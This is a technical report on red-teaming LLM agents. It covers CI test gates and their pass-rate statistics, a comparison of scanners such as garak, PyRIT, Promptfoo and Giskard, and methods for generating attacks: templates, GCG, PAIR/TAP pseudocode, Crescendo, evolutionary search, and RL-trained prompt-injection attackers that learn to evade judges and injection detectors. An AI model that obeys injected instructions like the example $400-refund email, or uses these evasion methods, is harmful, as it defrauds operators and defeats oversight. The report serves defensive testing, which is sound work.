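A further check required the reply to be longer than 40 characters, to catch a bot that passes by refusing everything. The bot passed that too, by declining the request and listing the topics it could help with, but it never did the harmless task in the message, summarising a customer's feedback. Giskard admits the length check is crude and recommends a stricter one. For the shop's agent, a good regression test would be an email with a genuine question about a late parcel and a hidden demand for $400. The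 agent would pass only if the payment record contained no refund above $100 and the customer got an answer about the parcel.

According to Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, the framework can automatically find test cases that the same target failed before, combine them with new ones and run them again. It identifies the target by its label, so it won't find the earlier failures if a team changes that label. It also searches only the local database. Many CI services start each run on a fresh machine, where that database would be empty unless the team saves and restores it between runs.

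### The arithmetic of a gate

A gate has to turn noisy results into a decision to pass or block a change. Suppose 2% of attacks on the support agent currently succeed, and the team has decided to accept that rate for now. The gate runs 100 attacks and passes the change if at most three succeed.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of failing, the probability of exactly *k* failures is C(100, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 100. This gives 13.3% for no failures, 27.1% for one, 27.3% for two and 18.2% for three, or 85.9% for three or fewer. The gate therefore blocks about 14% of builds (versions assembled for testing) whose agent is no worse than before, and lets through about 26% of builds whose failure rate has risen to 5%.

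Other rules make different trade-offs:

| Rule for passing | Blocks an unchanged agent (2%) | Blocks a worse agent (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 attempts | 87% | 99% |
| At most 3 failures in 100 | 14% | 74% |
| At most 3 in 100, with a second run if the first fails | 2% | 55% |
| At most 7 failures in 200 | 5% | 79% |

By default, Promptfoo allows no failures, which would stop the shop's developers almost every time. One of Promptfoo's examples instead blocks a release when the failure rate exceeds 15%. On 100 attempts, an agent whose failure rate had risen from 2% to 10% would pass that gate 96% of the time. The company adds that the right threshold depends on the application.

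Even a perfect score on 100 attempts rules out only failure rates above roughly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because an agent with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Comparing two versions takes more data still, because both rates are uncertain. The standard formula for the number of attempts per version is

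*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 5%, the answer is roughly 590 attempts per version. For 2% and 3%, it is about 3,800. The shop's 120 tests on each pull request can't detect changes of this size reliably, whereas its nightly scan of 1,200 could detect the larger one.

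These figures assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and independent of the others. But two of the shop's 100 attacks might work every time and the other 98 never. An unchanged agent would then fail the same two tests in every run, and the gate would produce no false alarms. Most suites probably fall between these two extremes. Before choosing a threshold, it is worth running the suite ten times on an unchanged agent to see how much the results vary.

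Errors can also distort the pass rate. Promptfoo's sample scripts divide passes by passes plus failures, leaving out tests that ended in an error. If 90 tests time out and the other ten pass, the pass rate is 100%. A sensible gate would also limit the number of errors.

### Making the result more reliable

Running more attempts helps if the team counts all of them. A gate that runs 200 attempts and allows up to seven failures raises fewer false alarms than the original gate and catches more bad builds. Letting a failed build pass on a retest also reduces false alarms, but it lets through nearly half of the builds whose failure rate has risen to 5%.

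Common CI practice can hide attacks that work only some of the time. Datadog's *Auto Test Retries* describes a feature that reruns a failing test up to five times by default. This suits ordinary software tests, where an occasional failure often comes from a slow network, but an attack that works occasionally is still a vulnerability. If one pass is enough to clear the test, an attack that works half the time will block only one build in 64 on average, because all six attempts must fail. Real attackers can also retry, as CAISI's staff did successfully. Teams that repeat tests also need to turn off caching, which saves money by reusing stored responses, or each repeat will return the same response.

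It also helps to test the old and new versions side by side. If the company hosting the model has just changed the model, both versions will probably fail more often, so no one will blame the developer who edited the prompt. Giskard's *Run the Scan in CI* shows how to run one saved suite against two versions, and warns that a small change in the pass rate is noise. Individual cases are often more informative than totals. When an attack fails on the old version and works on the new one, the developer can repeat it 20 times on each.

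Giskard considers a no-failures rule suitable for a small suite whose results somebody has already checked. For large generated suites, it reports that teams often use a threshold because errors by the judge would otherwise stop some builds for no reason. A more useful way to choose between the two rules is by whether the check has a certain answer. Code can establish that a payment exceeded $100 or that a reply contained a full card number, but a judge has to decide whether the agent was rude. Promptfoo calls the results of its custom tests deterministic, but some of its examples use a model as the grader, and those tests should use a threshold.

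Even when a test's result is certain, the agent's behavior can vary between runs. It could pay $400 today and refuse tomorrow, so a gate that allows no failures might block a harmless change to the agent's greeting. That would annoy the developer, but a recorded $400 payment is a real fault whichever change caused it. The best remedy is to make the payment tool reject anything above $100, whatever the agent requests. The test should then pass every time, and a failure would mean that somebody had broken the tool's limit.

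### How pipelines go wrong

The people who built the application usually write the tests, and they tend to overlook the same things in both. A developer who forgot that the new store-credit tool needed a limit will probably leave store credit out of the policies too. Having a model generate the attacks doesn't solve this, because it works from the developer's description. Similarly, if a developer mistakenly tells Giskard that an agent accepts only single messages, the scan drops the attacks that build up over a conversation. The shop could ask its customer-service staff to read the description, since they know what people try to get away with. It could also turn anything the outside consultant finds into a new test.

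Developers also tune the agent to the test suite, often without meaning to. They see a failed test, add a sentence to the prompt and rerun the test until it passes. Giskard's demonstration does this openly, with a new prompt that names the two weaknesses the scan had found. The score improves whether or not the agent has become harder to attack in general. A team can guard against this by hiding some attacks from developers and running them only before major releases, though these attacks also become outdated if nobody replaces them.

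Noise makes the gate less effective more slowly. If the shop's developers make ten changes a week, the gate that allows three failures in 100 will block one or two of them by chance. People investigate the first few times, but after a month they rerun the test until it passes or raise the threshold. Promptfoo also lets a team change the exit code for failed tests. If the team sets it to zero, the attacks still run and the report still lists the failures, but they no longer block the release.

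## What each kind finds, misses and costs

A test's chance of catching a fault in the shop's support agent depends largely on whether the tester knows the rule the agent broke and is testing when the fault appears. An outside consultant and the shop's own developers differ greatly in both respects.

### Six faults in the support agent

Suppose the consultant tests the agent once, before launch, knowing only that it answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The developers run a pipeline framework on every change and again each night. Six plausible faults would probably fare as follows:

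| Fault | Consultant with garak or PyRIT | Developers with Promptfoo or Giskard |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known jailbreak works | Very likely to find it | Likely, if they turned on those tests |
| The agent refunds more than $100 | Unlikely without knowing the limit | Likely, if the test reads payment records |
| It reveals another customer's order | Possible with two test accounts | Likely with two test accounts |
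| It obeys an instruction hidden in an email | Likely, including unusual versions | Likely for common versions |
| An old fault returns after a model update | Only at the next assessment | Likely at the next nightly run |
| A connected service has a security flaw | Possible, if the assessment covers that service | Unlikely |

Garak is strongest on the jailbreak because it tries its whole stock of known attacks, whether or not anyone at the shop has heard of them. Pipeline frameworks can replay published attacks too, but a team that worries mainly about refunds may never turn them on. Pipeline frameworks are stronger on the refund limit, because an outside consultant who doesn't know the limit has no reason to think anything went wrong when the agent pays $140 for a broken lamp.

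Either tester can check for leaked orders by giving one test account an order with an invented reference number, then writing from another account to try to obtain that number. If the number appears in a reply, the agent has leaked it, and no judge has to interpret the text. The developers still have an advantage because they know how the agent looks up orders. If it accepts a postcode instead of an order number, they can test that, while a consultant might not think of it.

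The consultant may do better on hidden instructions, because two days of studying this particular agent allows them to build an attack around patterns in its replies, as the red teamers did in CAISI's tests. A test short enough for a developer to wait for can't do that. However, the consultant will have left by the time the hosting company updates the model, so the nightly run is the shop's best chance of noticing that an old fault has come back.

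Neither kind is good at finding faults in a connected service, such as the courier's server that the agent uses to track parcels. Promptfoo's documentation does list tests for SQL and shell injection, in which an attacker's text ends up running as a command on a database or server, according to TechInformed. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, reports that Dreadnode's platform also looks for vulnerabilities in an agent's MCP servers, programs that give agents access to tools through a shared standard. But the courier wouldn't want hundreds of hostile requests a night, so the shop's pipeline would probably use a stand-in for the courier's server, which wouldn't have the real server's flaws. Finding those flaws takes an ordinary security test and the courier's permission.

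The table is a prediction based on how the tools work. A team can check it by planting each fault in a test copy of its agent and seeing which tests detect it. Two published studies have examined some of these tools directly, but neither ran both kinds on a working application.

### Four scanners, four models

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research believe theirs was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (a Meta test suite focused on models that write code) against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The scanners supplied about 5,000 prompts in total, nearly three-quarters of them from garak, and each scanner used its own judge to classify attacks as successful or not. They then labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to measure how often the judges were right.

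| Scanner | Attack type | Prompts | ASR across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% |
| garak | Calculated from model weights | 41 | 36–51% |
| garak | Biased or abusive text | 2,852 | 11–25% |
| garak | Harmful code | 252 | 46–82% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% |
| Giskard | Biased or abusive text | 100 | 16–40% |
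| CyberSecEval | Harmful or insecure code | 757 | 10–20% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% |

These rates don't support a ranking of the scanners, though Brokman and colleagues conclude from them that garak's attacks are of the highest quality and that scanners built around static attacks are more effective. Each scanner used its own goals and its own judge, so a high ASR could mean strong attacks, easy goals or a lenient judge. In the tests involving code, garak's rate is roughly four times CyberSecEval's, but the two test different behaviours, and a model could easily show one without the other. Garak's prompts request malware, while many of CyberSecEval's tests give the model existing code and check whether it repeats an insecure practice.

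The scanners' results differ even on which model is safest. Giskard's lowest jailbreak rate was for GPT-4o, at 8%. Garak's was for Llama 3, at 39%, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. CyberSecEval's rates were nearly the same for all four models. A company that used one scanner to choose a model could have chosen a different model with another scanner.

The study is more convincing about the judges. At worst, garak's judge misjudged 37% of successful attacks. If a judge missed that many and raised no false alarms, a true attack success rate of 30% would appear as 19%. On CyberSecEval's code tests, the margin of error for all four models was nearly as large as the attack success rate or larger. For example, Command R had a reported rate of 10%, with a margin of about 19 points.

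Some of the mistakes were simple. One of Giskard's detectors treated any response containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak detector missed a successful attack because the response lacked a colon. LLM judges made subtler errors. PyRIT's judge identified the harmful part of a response that refused and then gave a harmful answer, but still passed it because it contained a refusal. In one Giskard test, the judge failed a good refusal to help with hacking because the assistant hadn't offered users a way to report problems, a requirement that a model had invented. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied mostly on LLM judges, were still the more reliable pair overall.

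These findings describe software from the second half of 2024, when Garak was at version 0.9 and PyRIT at 0.2. Giskard has since replaced the scanner that the team tested. The targets were also bare models with no order database or refund tool, so the study couldn't show whether tests written for a particular application find more of its faults. Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum accuracy for judges, and that a scanner whose judge falls below it for some type of vulnerability shouldn't count as testing for that type. It would be sensible for buyers to adopt this rule now, since they can check a judge against 100 responses labelled by hand, which takes an afternoon.

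### PyRIT against agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) asks how well one outside tool copes with agents. The Alliance, an industry association, carried out the evaluation with the OWASP AI Exchange and published it in June. It compared PyRIT's features with the threats in its own guide to red-teaming agents:

- **Supported:** attempts to gain a more powerful role, plant false memories, or shift the agent's goal a little at a time.
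- **Partly supported:** misuse of tools, and changes in behaviour over long tasks.
- **Not supported:** tracking the agent's internal state, and attacks that involve several agents working together.

The word "supported" needs some care, because the Cloud Security Alliance configured GPT-4 services as its targets, not running agents. Its memory tests send the model a false claim that somebody gave it special permission earlier, and the judge checks whether the model refuses to act on it. They don't test whether a false entry stays in an agent's memory and affects the next customer, which the shop would need to know.

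Testing for tool misuse has the same problem. PyRIT could check what the model wrote about using a tool, but not whether a tool was used. The consultant's custom scorer checks this by reading the payment records, but that takes extra engineering. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise says that testers would have to connect PyRIT to the agent's logs.

PyRIT has also added browser control since the evaluation. This should help with some of the integration work, but a browser won't show a payment that the application doesn't display.

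The evaluation rates PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80% and its support for checking a whole agent system at 40%. It gives no method for either number, so the list of threats is more useful. Its test plan also includes refusal rates of 90% and 95%, which look like examples of the output format rather than results. Under the plan, a well-guarded model should fail less than 5% of the time, but each of the two test suites has only 20 prompts. A model that refused all 20 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%, at the same 95% confidence level used for a pipeline's perfect score.

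### Where the money and time go

An outside assessment mainly requires expert time. The Cloud Security Alliance expects a PyRIT operator to set the objectives, choose the attacks, keep them up to date and interpret the results. Many well-known models refuse to write hostile prompts, so the operator has to find one that writes good attacks and another that judges them well. Connecting PyRIT to an unusual agent can take considerable engineering, and the operator then has to turn the stored results into a report the shop's managers can read.

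Computing time matters less. The 2024 version of garak used 3,947 prompts in the Fujitsu study. With garak's default of five responses per prompt, a scan would collect nearly 20,000 responses. That would take just under eight hours at the speed of Dreadnode's Llama Scout study. An agent that works by email would take longer, but the consultant may run the scan only once or twice a year.

In a pipeline, by contrast, each run is cheap but the runs never stop. At ten changes a week with 120 tests each, plus 1,200 tests every night, the shop would pay for about half a million tests a year. If the gate also blocks 14% of harmless changes and a developer spends half an hour on each false alarm, that adds about 37 hours of work a year. The pipeline seems good value for an agent that can give away money. For a chatbot that only recites opening hours, the shop could reasonably skip the nightly run.

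Pipeline tests also need maintenance when the software they depend on is discontinued. OpenAI has scheduled its hosted testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommends Promptfoo as a replacement (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*). Under OpenAI's migration guide, developers recreate their prompts, test cases and pass conditions in a Promptfoo file and run them again, separately from any earlier results. Gonzales warns that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than one that failed, because the pipeline may still approve the release. If a test run should produce 120 results and produces none, the pipeline should therefore block the change.

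### Who owns the test

Two of the companies that make these tools found buyers in 2026. Promptfoo's project page now describes the company as part of OpenAI, so OpenAI appears to have completed its purchase. In November, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode for a reported $95 million (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). The companies expected to complete that deal in CrowdStrike's fourth fiscal quarter, which ends in January 2027, so it was probably still pending in early December.

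Customers want tests built into the platforms where they create their agents, which gives vendors a commercial reason to add them. OpenAI plans to build red teaming into Frontier, its platform for business agents, along with records of what a company tested and how the results changed. Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), says businesses require such testing before they let agents near live systems, and expects platforms without it to lose sales.

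A better technical argument for built-in tests is that a platform that runs an agent can record every tool the agent uses, so its judge could check what the agent did instead of relying on what it wrote. PyRIT lacked this ability in the Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation. Built-in tests would also reach the many small teams that would never install a separate framework.

A model maker has an interest in how its own models score. If the shop's agent runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI now supplies the model under test, the testing software and the default judge. OpenAI could deliberately weaken a test, but nothing suggests that it has, and neglect seems more likely. The company might be slow to add an attack that its own models handle badly, or put less work into supporting a competitor's models. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an investor-research page, predicts that businesses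 using several companies' models will have a reason to buy their tests elsewhere, even though Promptfoo still works with all of them. This guess about buyers is plausible, but it is not evidence that the tests have got worse.

Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting a range of models, TechInformed reports. Its open licence is also a safeguard, since anyone can inspect the code, notice that a test is missing, or develop a separate copy. But the free version could stay open and still fall behind, because the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep running the remote service that writes many of the attacks. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it gave no timetable for moving features into Frontier and didn't explain how it would charge for them.

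The shop can protect itself fairly cheaply by having a model from another company judge a few hundred saved responses, then reading the ones where the two judges disagree. It can also keep its most important tests as ordinary emails with a few lines of code that check the payment record. These tests would be easy to move to another framework.

CrowdStrike's position is different because it makes its money from security software. It plans to add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, a product that protects agents, and to use the findings to recommend improvements, according to Deutscher. A model maker may benefit when a test finds few problems, so buyers have reason to check its clean results closely. They have similar reason to check a security company's severity ratings, since it may benefit when a test finds many problems.

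### When somebody else needs the answer

The shop can decide for itself whether its pipeline tests are good enough for a new greeting. A payment company deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds has less reason to rely on those tests, because the shop's developers chose the attacks, set the threshold and may have rewritten the prompt until the tests passed. Even honest developers could have overlooked store credit. Insurers and large business customers have the same problem, so they have good reason to ask for an assessment by someone who had no part in building the agent.

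An assessment's independence depends on who chooses the attacks and controls the results, not on which tool they use. If the shop's own developers run garak, they choose the probes and decide which results to pass on. A consultant can run Promptfoo with freshly written policies and reach conclusions that the developers can't influence. The payment company should ask who chose the attacks, which version of the agent the assessors tested, whether they saw the payment records, and whether the shop could hold back any results.

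In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The shop's payment company has little need for embedded assessors, but the rules on conflicts and publication would be worth copying at any size, because an assessor who hopes for more work from the shop, or needs its permission to report a failure, is only partly independent.

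### Choosing and combining them

Brokman and colleagues place the scanners on a range from ready-to-use to do-it-yourself. They recommend garak for groups that manage many different applications, and customisable tools for companies with a single product. Of the customisable tools, Giskard needs less manual work, while PyRIT suits red teams that want to write their own attacks and are willing to work on the prompts. Following this advice, a bank with 40 chatbots might start by running garak on all of them. The shop has one agent that can fail in one expensive way, so it should start by writing down the refund and privacy rules and testing the agent against them after every change. An occasional garak scan would then cover known attacks that nobody at the shop thought of.

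The two kinds of testing are most useful when developers add outside findings to the pipeline. Suppose the consultant discovers that the agent obeys an instruction in an attached Word document and refunds $400. The developers had tested only the text of emails. They should first repeat the attack perhaps 20 times on a test copy to see how often it works. If it works only six times in 20, a single failed attempt after the fix would be weak evidence that the fix worked. Then they can make the payment tool reject anything above $100 and change how the agent handles attachments.

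The original document becomes a regression test that checks the payment record. This shows whether that particular attack works again. To check for similar attacks, the developers can add a policy on instructions in attachments, so that the framework writes new versions, and try the same trick on store credit. It also helps if the consultant returns to try a new attack on the fixed agent, because the developers are now too familiar with the old one.

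The shop could also keep the consultant's PyRIT script and run it in the pipeline. The Cloud Security Alliance did this with pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, and found PyRIT well suited to automation. However, the team has to build the connection to its CI system. It would also have a second framework to maintain, and a PyRIT script saved in June might have stopped working after July's release. For a single attack, copying the document and the payment check into the framework the shop already uses is usually simpler.

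The developers can also share their policies and recent results with the consultant, who then won't spend expensive hours rediscovering what the nightly run already tests. But the consultant will also start to see the agent as the developers do, and may miss the same things. A reasonable compromise is to let the consultant work without the documents for the first day or two.

Some findings aren't worth adding to the pipeline. An outside campaign might produce 40 successful emails that all use the same trick, and adding them all would slow down every change but test little that is new. The developers could add two or three to the regular suite, and the consultant could add the rest to the attacks that the shop hides from the developers until a major release.

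## How attacks are generated

Methods for generating hostile emails differ mainly in how much they use the support agent's replies to improve later attacks. A stored list of attacks stays the same regardless of the replies. At the other extreme, a program sends thousands of emails and uses the results to retrain the model that writes the emails. Using the replies usually makes the attacks stronger, but it requires more queries (messages sent to the target), which take time and often cost money.

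### Attacks written in advance

A static attack needs a list of templates and a list of goals. The framework puts each goal into each template, sends the resulting prompt and has the judge score the reply. Ten templates and 20 goals make 200 queries, and the output is the list of combinations that worked.

Lists of attack templates can work well against undefended models. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) tested prompt injections on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about a document. A template combining several old tricks succeeded 85% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but 7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. A template may also work on only one model. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites published results for a well-known jailbreak template that worked for 90% of goals on the open model Vicuna and for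 none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Mechanical rewriting changes the form of an existing attack by encoding, translating or paraphrasing it, as garak's buffs and PyRIT's converters do. A filter that looks for certain words may miss them in another form, and a model's safety training is often weaker in less common languages. The program applies every rewriting to every attack, so the number of queries multiplies. With ten rewritings, used singly or in ordered pairs, 200 attack emails become 200 × (1 + 10 + 90) = 20,200, including the originals. Many of these will fail because the target can't read the disguised message. A judge that checks only for refusals could count a confused reply as a success.

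### Borrowing an open model's gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method, adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a request and improves the string one swap at a time. It requires an open model, whose weights the tester can read. GCG uses the gradient, a calculation of how changes to the input would affect the output, to shortlist swaps that should make the model more likely to comply. It then tries some of these on the model, keeps the best and repeats.

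The search for an attack string runs on an open model and takes a lot of computing. Its output is a request followed by what usually looks like gibberish. The tester sends this to the closed target, hoping that it works there too. Because the search took place on the open model, the closed target needs only one query per string.

Many of these strings don't transfer to other models. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), GCG succeeded 32% of the time when it attacked Llama 3.1 8B directly, but the best transferred attacks succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 1% on GPT-4o. A filter for improbable text also caught 85% of GCG's attacks. Agents pose another problem, according to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because they alternate between writing text and calling tools, and no gradient passes through a tool call. Recent papers mostly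 use GCG as a baseline, but it is still worth trying when the target runs on an open model.

### An attacker model in a loop

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), also from 2023, doesn't need any weights. It gives an LLM the goal and lets it revise the attack after each reply:

```
history = empty
repeat up to N times:
    prompt = attacker(goal, history)
    reply  = target(prompt)
    score  = judge(goal, reply)
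    if score is high enough: return prompt
    add prompt, reply and score to history
return "no attack found"
```

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) turns the same loop into a branching search:

```
branches = [empty history]
repeat up to D times:
    candidates = B new prompts from each branch
    remove candidates that have drifted off the goal
    send the rest to the target and score the replies
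    if any score is high enough: return that prompt
    branches = the W candidates with the best scores
return "no attack found"
```

If the support agent answers the first email by saying that large refunds need a manager's approval, PAIR's attacker can build on that information. But it may then use all its remaining attempts on pretexts involving managers when a different one would have worked. TAP keeps trying other pretexts too, though it may drop a promising one if the judge gives it a low score early on.

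In tests by Yin and colleagues, PAIR used an average of 43.8 queries per case and TAP used 48.3. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, PAIR succeeded 16% of the time and TAP 11%, both better than the template. Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, however, both reached only 68%, compared with the template's 85%. A good static attack can therefore be stronger than an adaptive one, at least when a small model writes the adaptive attack, as in this test. Both methods remain in use. PyRIT includes TAP, and He and colleagues used TAP in 2026 to test agents they had trained to resist injection.

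### Building up over a conversation

Crescendo, from 2024, spreads an attack over several messages. The input is a goal and a limit on the number of turns. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then uses each answer to move a little closer to the goal. If the target refuses, the attacker can go back and try a smaller step. With the shop's agent, the attacker might begin by asking about damaged goods and bring up money only in the sixth email.

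A Crescendo run uses one query per turn, plus any retries, and produces a whole conversation. Dheekonda and colleagues attribute Crescendo's success to models' tendency to stay consistent with their earlier responses. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of them. But Crescendo cannot build on earlier turns if the agent treats every email as a new case, and a long conversation can also end in an answer that is on topic but harmless.

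### Searching for variety

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so running them on 100 goals may turn up the same trick 100 times. Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, searches for a variety of attacks. The tester draws up a grid, perhaps with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. The program takes an attack from one cell, has an LLM adapt it to another, and sends the new version to the target. A judge compares the result with that of the attack already in the second cell, and the program keeps the better attack.

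The output is a grid of attacks, which also shows where attacks failed. Each candidate requires at least one query, so filling a large grid can take thousands. The search varies attacks only along the dimensions the tester chose. If the shop's grid has no row for store credit, the program isn't directed to try it.

Grid searches of this kind were still among the strongest methods in 2026. He and colleagues used one as a stress test, alongside TAP, and report that the grid search had the highest success rates against recent defences. Both methods can need hundreds of runs of the agent for a single task.

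REPRO, from 2026, is an evolutionary search that keeps a population of 24 attacks. In each round it carries over the best three and has an LLM produce new ones from the most promising. The LLM also combines attacks by reading two or three, working out what makes each effective and writing a new one that uses all their strengths. REPRO keeps a running score for each of its 58 rewriting strategies, favouring those that have worked before while still trying neglected ones. Another component sorts refusals into six types and recommends a response to each.

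Alotaibi and Ahmed tested these components by removing them one at a time and attacking 50 goals on two models:

| Version | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full REPRO | 100% | 98% |
| Without combining attacks | 90% | 90% |
| Without learned choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| Without sorting refusals | 100% | 94% |

Combining attacks and learning which strategies work probably help with a few difficult goals. There is little evidence that sorting refusals helps. Each version ran only once, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

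REPRO's reported success rate is 100% on all 36 models tested. Each search ran until its judge accepted an attack or it reached a generous limit, so the figure means only that the search eventually found an attack the judge accepted for every goal. The 211 searches with surviving query logs used a median of 24 queries, a mean of 161 and a maximum of 5,589. The starting population usually contained 24 attacks, so more than half of these searches ended before any evolution took place. In most runs, that population included attacks saved from earlier goals.

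### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, so that it gets better at writing attacks in general. RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues, and PISmith, by Yin and colleagues, both train attackers to write prompt injections. They build on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of prompts. Prompt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then calculates the prompt's advantage:

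*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one prompt in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.7 and that of each other prompt is about −0.27. If all 15 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Against a well-defended target, every prompt fails in almost every group at first, so training stalls.

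RL-Hammer gets around this by attacking a weak model at the same time. The reward becomes

*r* = *αs*₁ + (1 − *α*)*s*₂

where *s*₁ is 1 if the attack works on the defended target, *s*₂ is 1 if it works on the weak model, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses RL-Hammer to test a defence, weights the two models 3:1 in the target's favour, making *α* 0.75. A prompt that beats only the weak model then earns 0.25, which is enough for learning to begin. Wen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, since an attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else.

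PISmith trains on the defended target alone. When successes are rare, it pushes the attacker to vary its output and multiplies the advantage of each successful prompt by

*γ* = 1 + (*γ*ₘₐₓ − 1)(*τ* − *r̄*) / *τ*

as long as *r̄* is below the threshold *τ*. Yin and colleagues set *γ*ₘₐₓ to 5 and *τ* to 0.5. For one success in 15, the multiplier is about 4.5 and the advantage rises from 3.7 to 16.7. With both changes, the attacker's one-shot rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B was 87%. It was 57% without the multiplier, 9% without the push for variety and 5% with neither. RL-Hammer reached 48% in the same test. The attackers didn't start from nothing, however, because their instructions already described a general tactic.

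Training produces a model that can write a new attack in one try, but it requires many queries to the target. PISmith used 15,000, and RL-Hammer's original settings (310 goals, eight prompts for each and 40 passes through the data) imply about 99,000. Wen and colleagues warn that a model provider might notice this many hostile queries and ban the tester. Training is easier to justify when there are many cases to test. If PISmith tries ten prompts per case after training, its total number of queries, including those used in training, falls below PAIR's at about 440 cases.

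Trained attackers are also specialised to their target model. RL-Hammer's attacker for GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time on that model and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1% on GPT-5 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tends to settle on one pattern, sometimes just a fixed opening and closing around the goal. He et al. found that PISmith's attacks succeeded more often but were not better training data for a defence.

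The training budget also affects how attacks compare. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith did better against nearly every defence with their full published training than with a budget matched to the benchmark's own attack. The benchmark's attack was still the strongest against eight of the defences. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses reinforcement learning more like a search, training on a single pair of user task and attacker goal until the attack works without disrupting the user's task, or until the query budget runs out.

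### Why a stronger attacker model helps

An attacker model has to infer why the target refused and produce a pretext that the target won't detect. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much general ability helps with this. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based attack on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using 50 harmful goals and up to 25 attempts at each. They first trained the attackers to stop refusing, because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks.

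An attacking model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and mathematics, which makes sense if attacks rely largely on persuasion.

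A framework that keeps the same attacker model for two years will tend to report that its targets are getting safer, even if a newer attacker model could break them easily. The shop should upgrade its attacker when it upgrades the agent's model.

Training can make up for some of the gap. RL-Hammer's attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, never succeeded against GPT-5 before training and succeeded 72% of the time afterwards. REPRO, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, is also meant to work with a small attacker. It used a seven-billion-parameter model for most targets and a larger one for four of the largest, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

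### When the attacker learns to fool the judge

A search keeps the attempts that the judge scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks, 44 failed attempts have a 36% chance of producing at least one false success. An attacker that learns from the scores produces more of these false successes. Suppose the shop's judge looks for the words "refund approved" in the agent's reply. The attacker will earn its reward by getting the agent to repeat those words without issuing a refund.

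When Wen and colleagues tried to reward variety, attackers exploited the automatic measures in this way. When the measure compared wording, the attacker changed capital letters and swapped words. When it compared meaning, the attacker put an unrelated question in front of the same attack. Both tactics improved the scores without changing the underlying trick. Wen and colleagues also rewarded attacks for getting past a detector, an ordinary LLM (GPT-4o mini) prompted to look for injections. Its detection rate fell from 85% to zero, while 97% of the attacks still worked.

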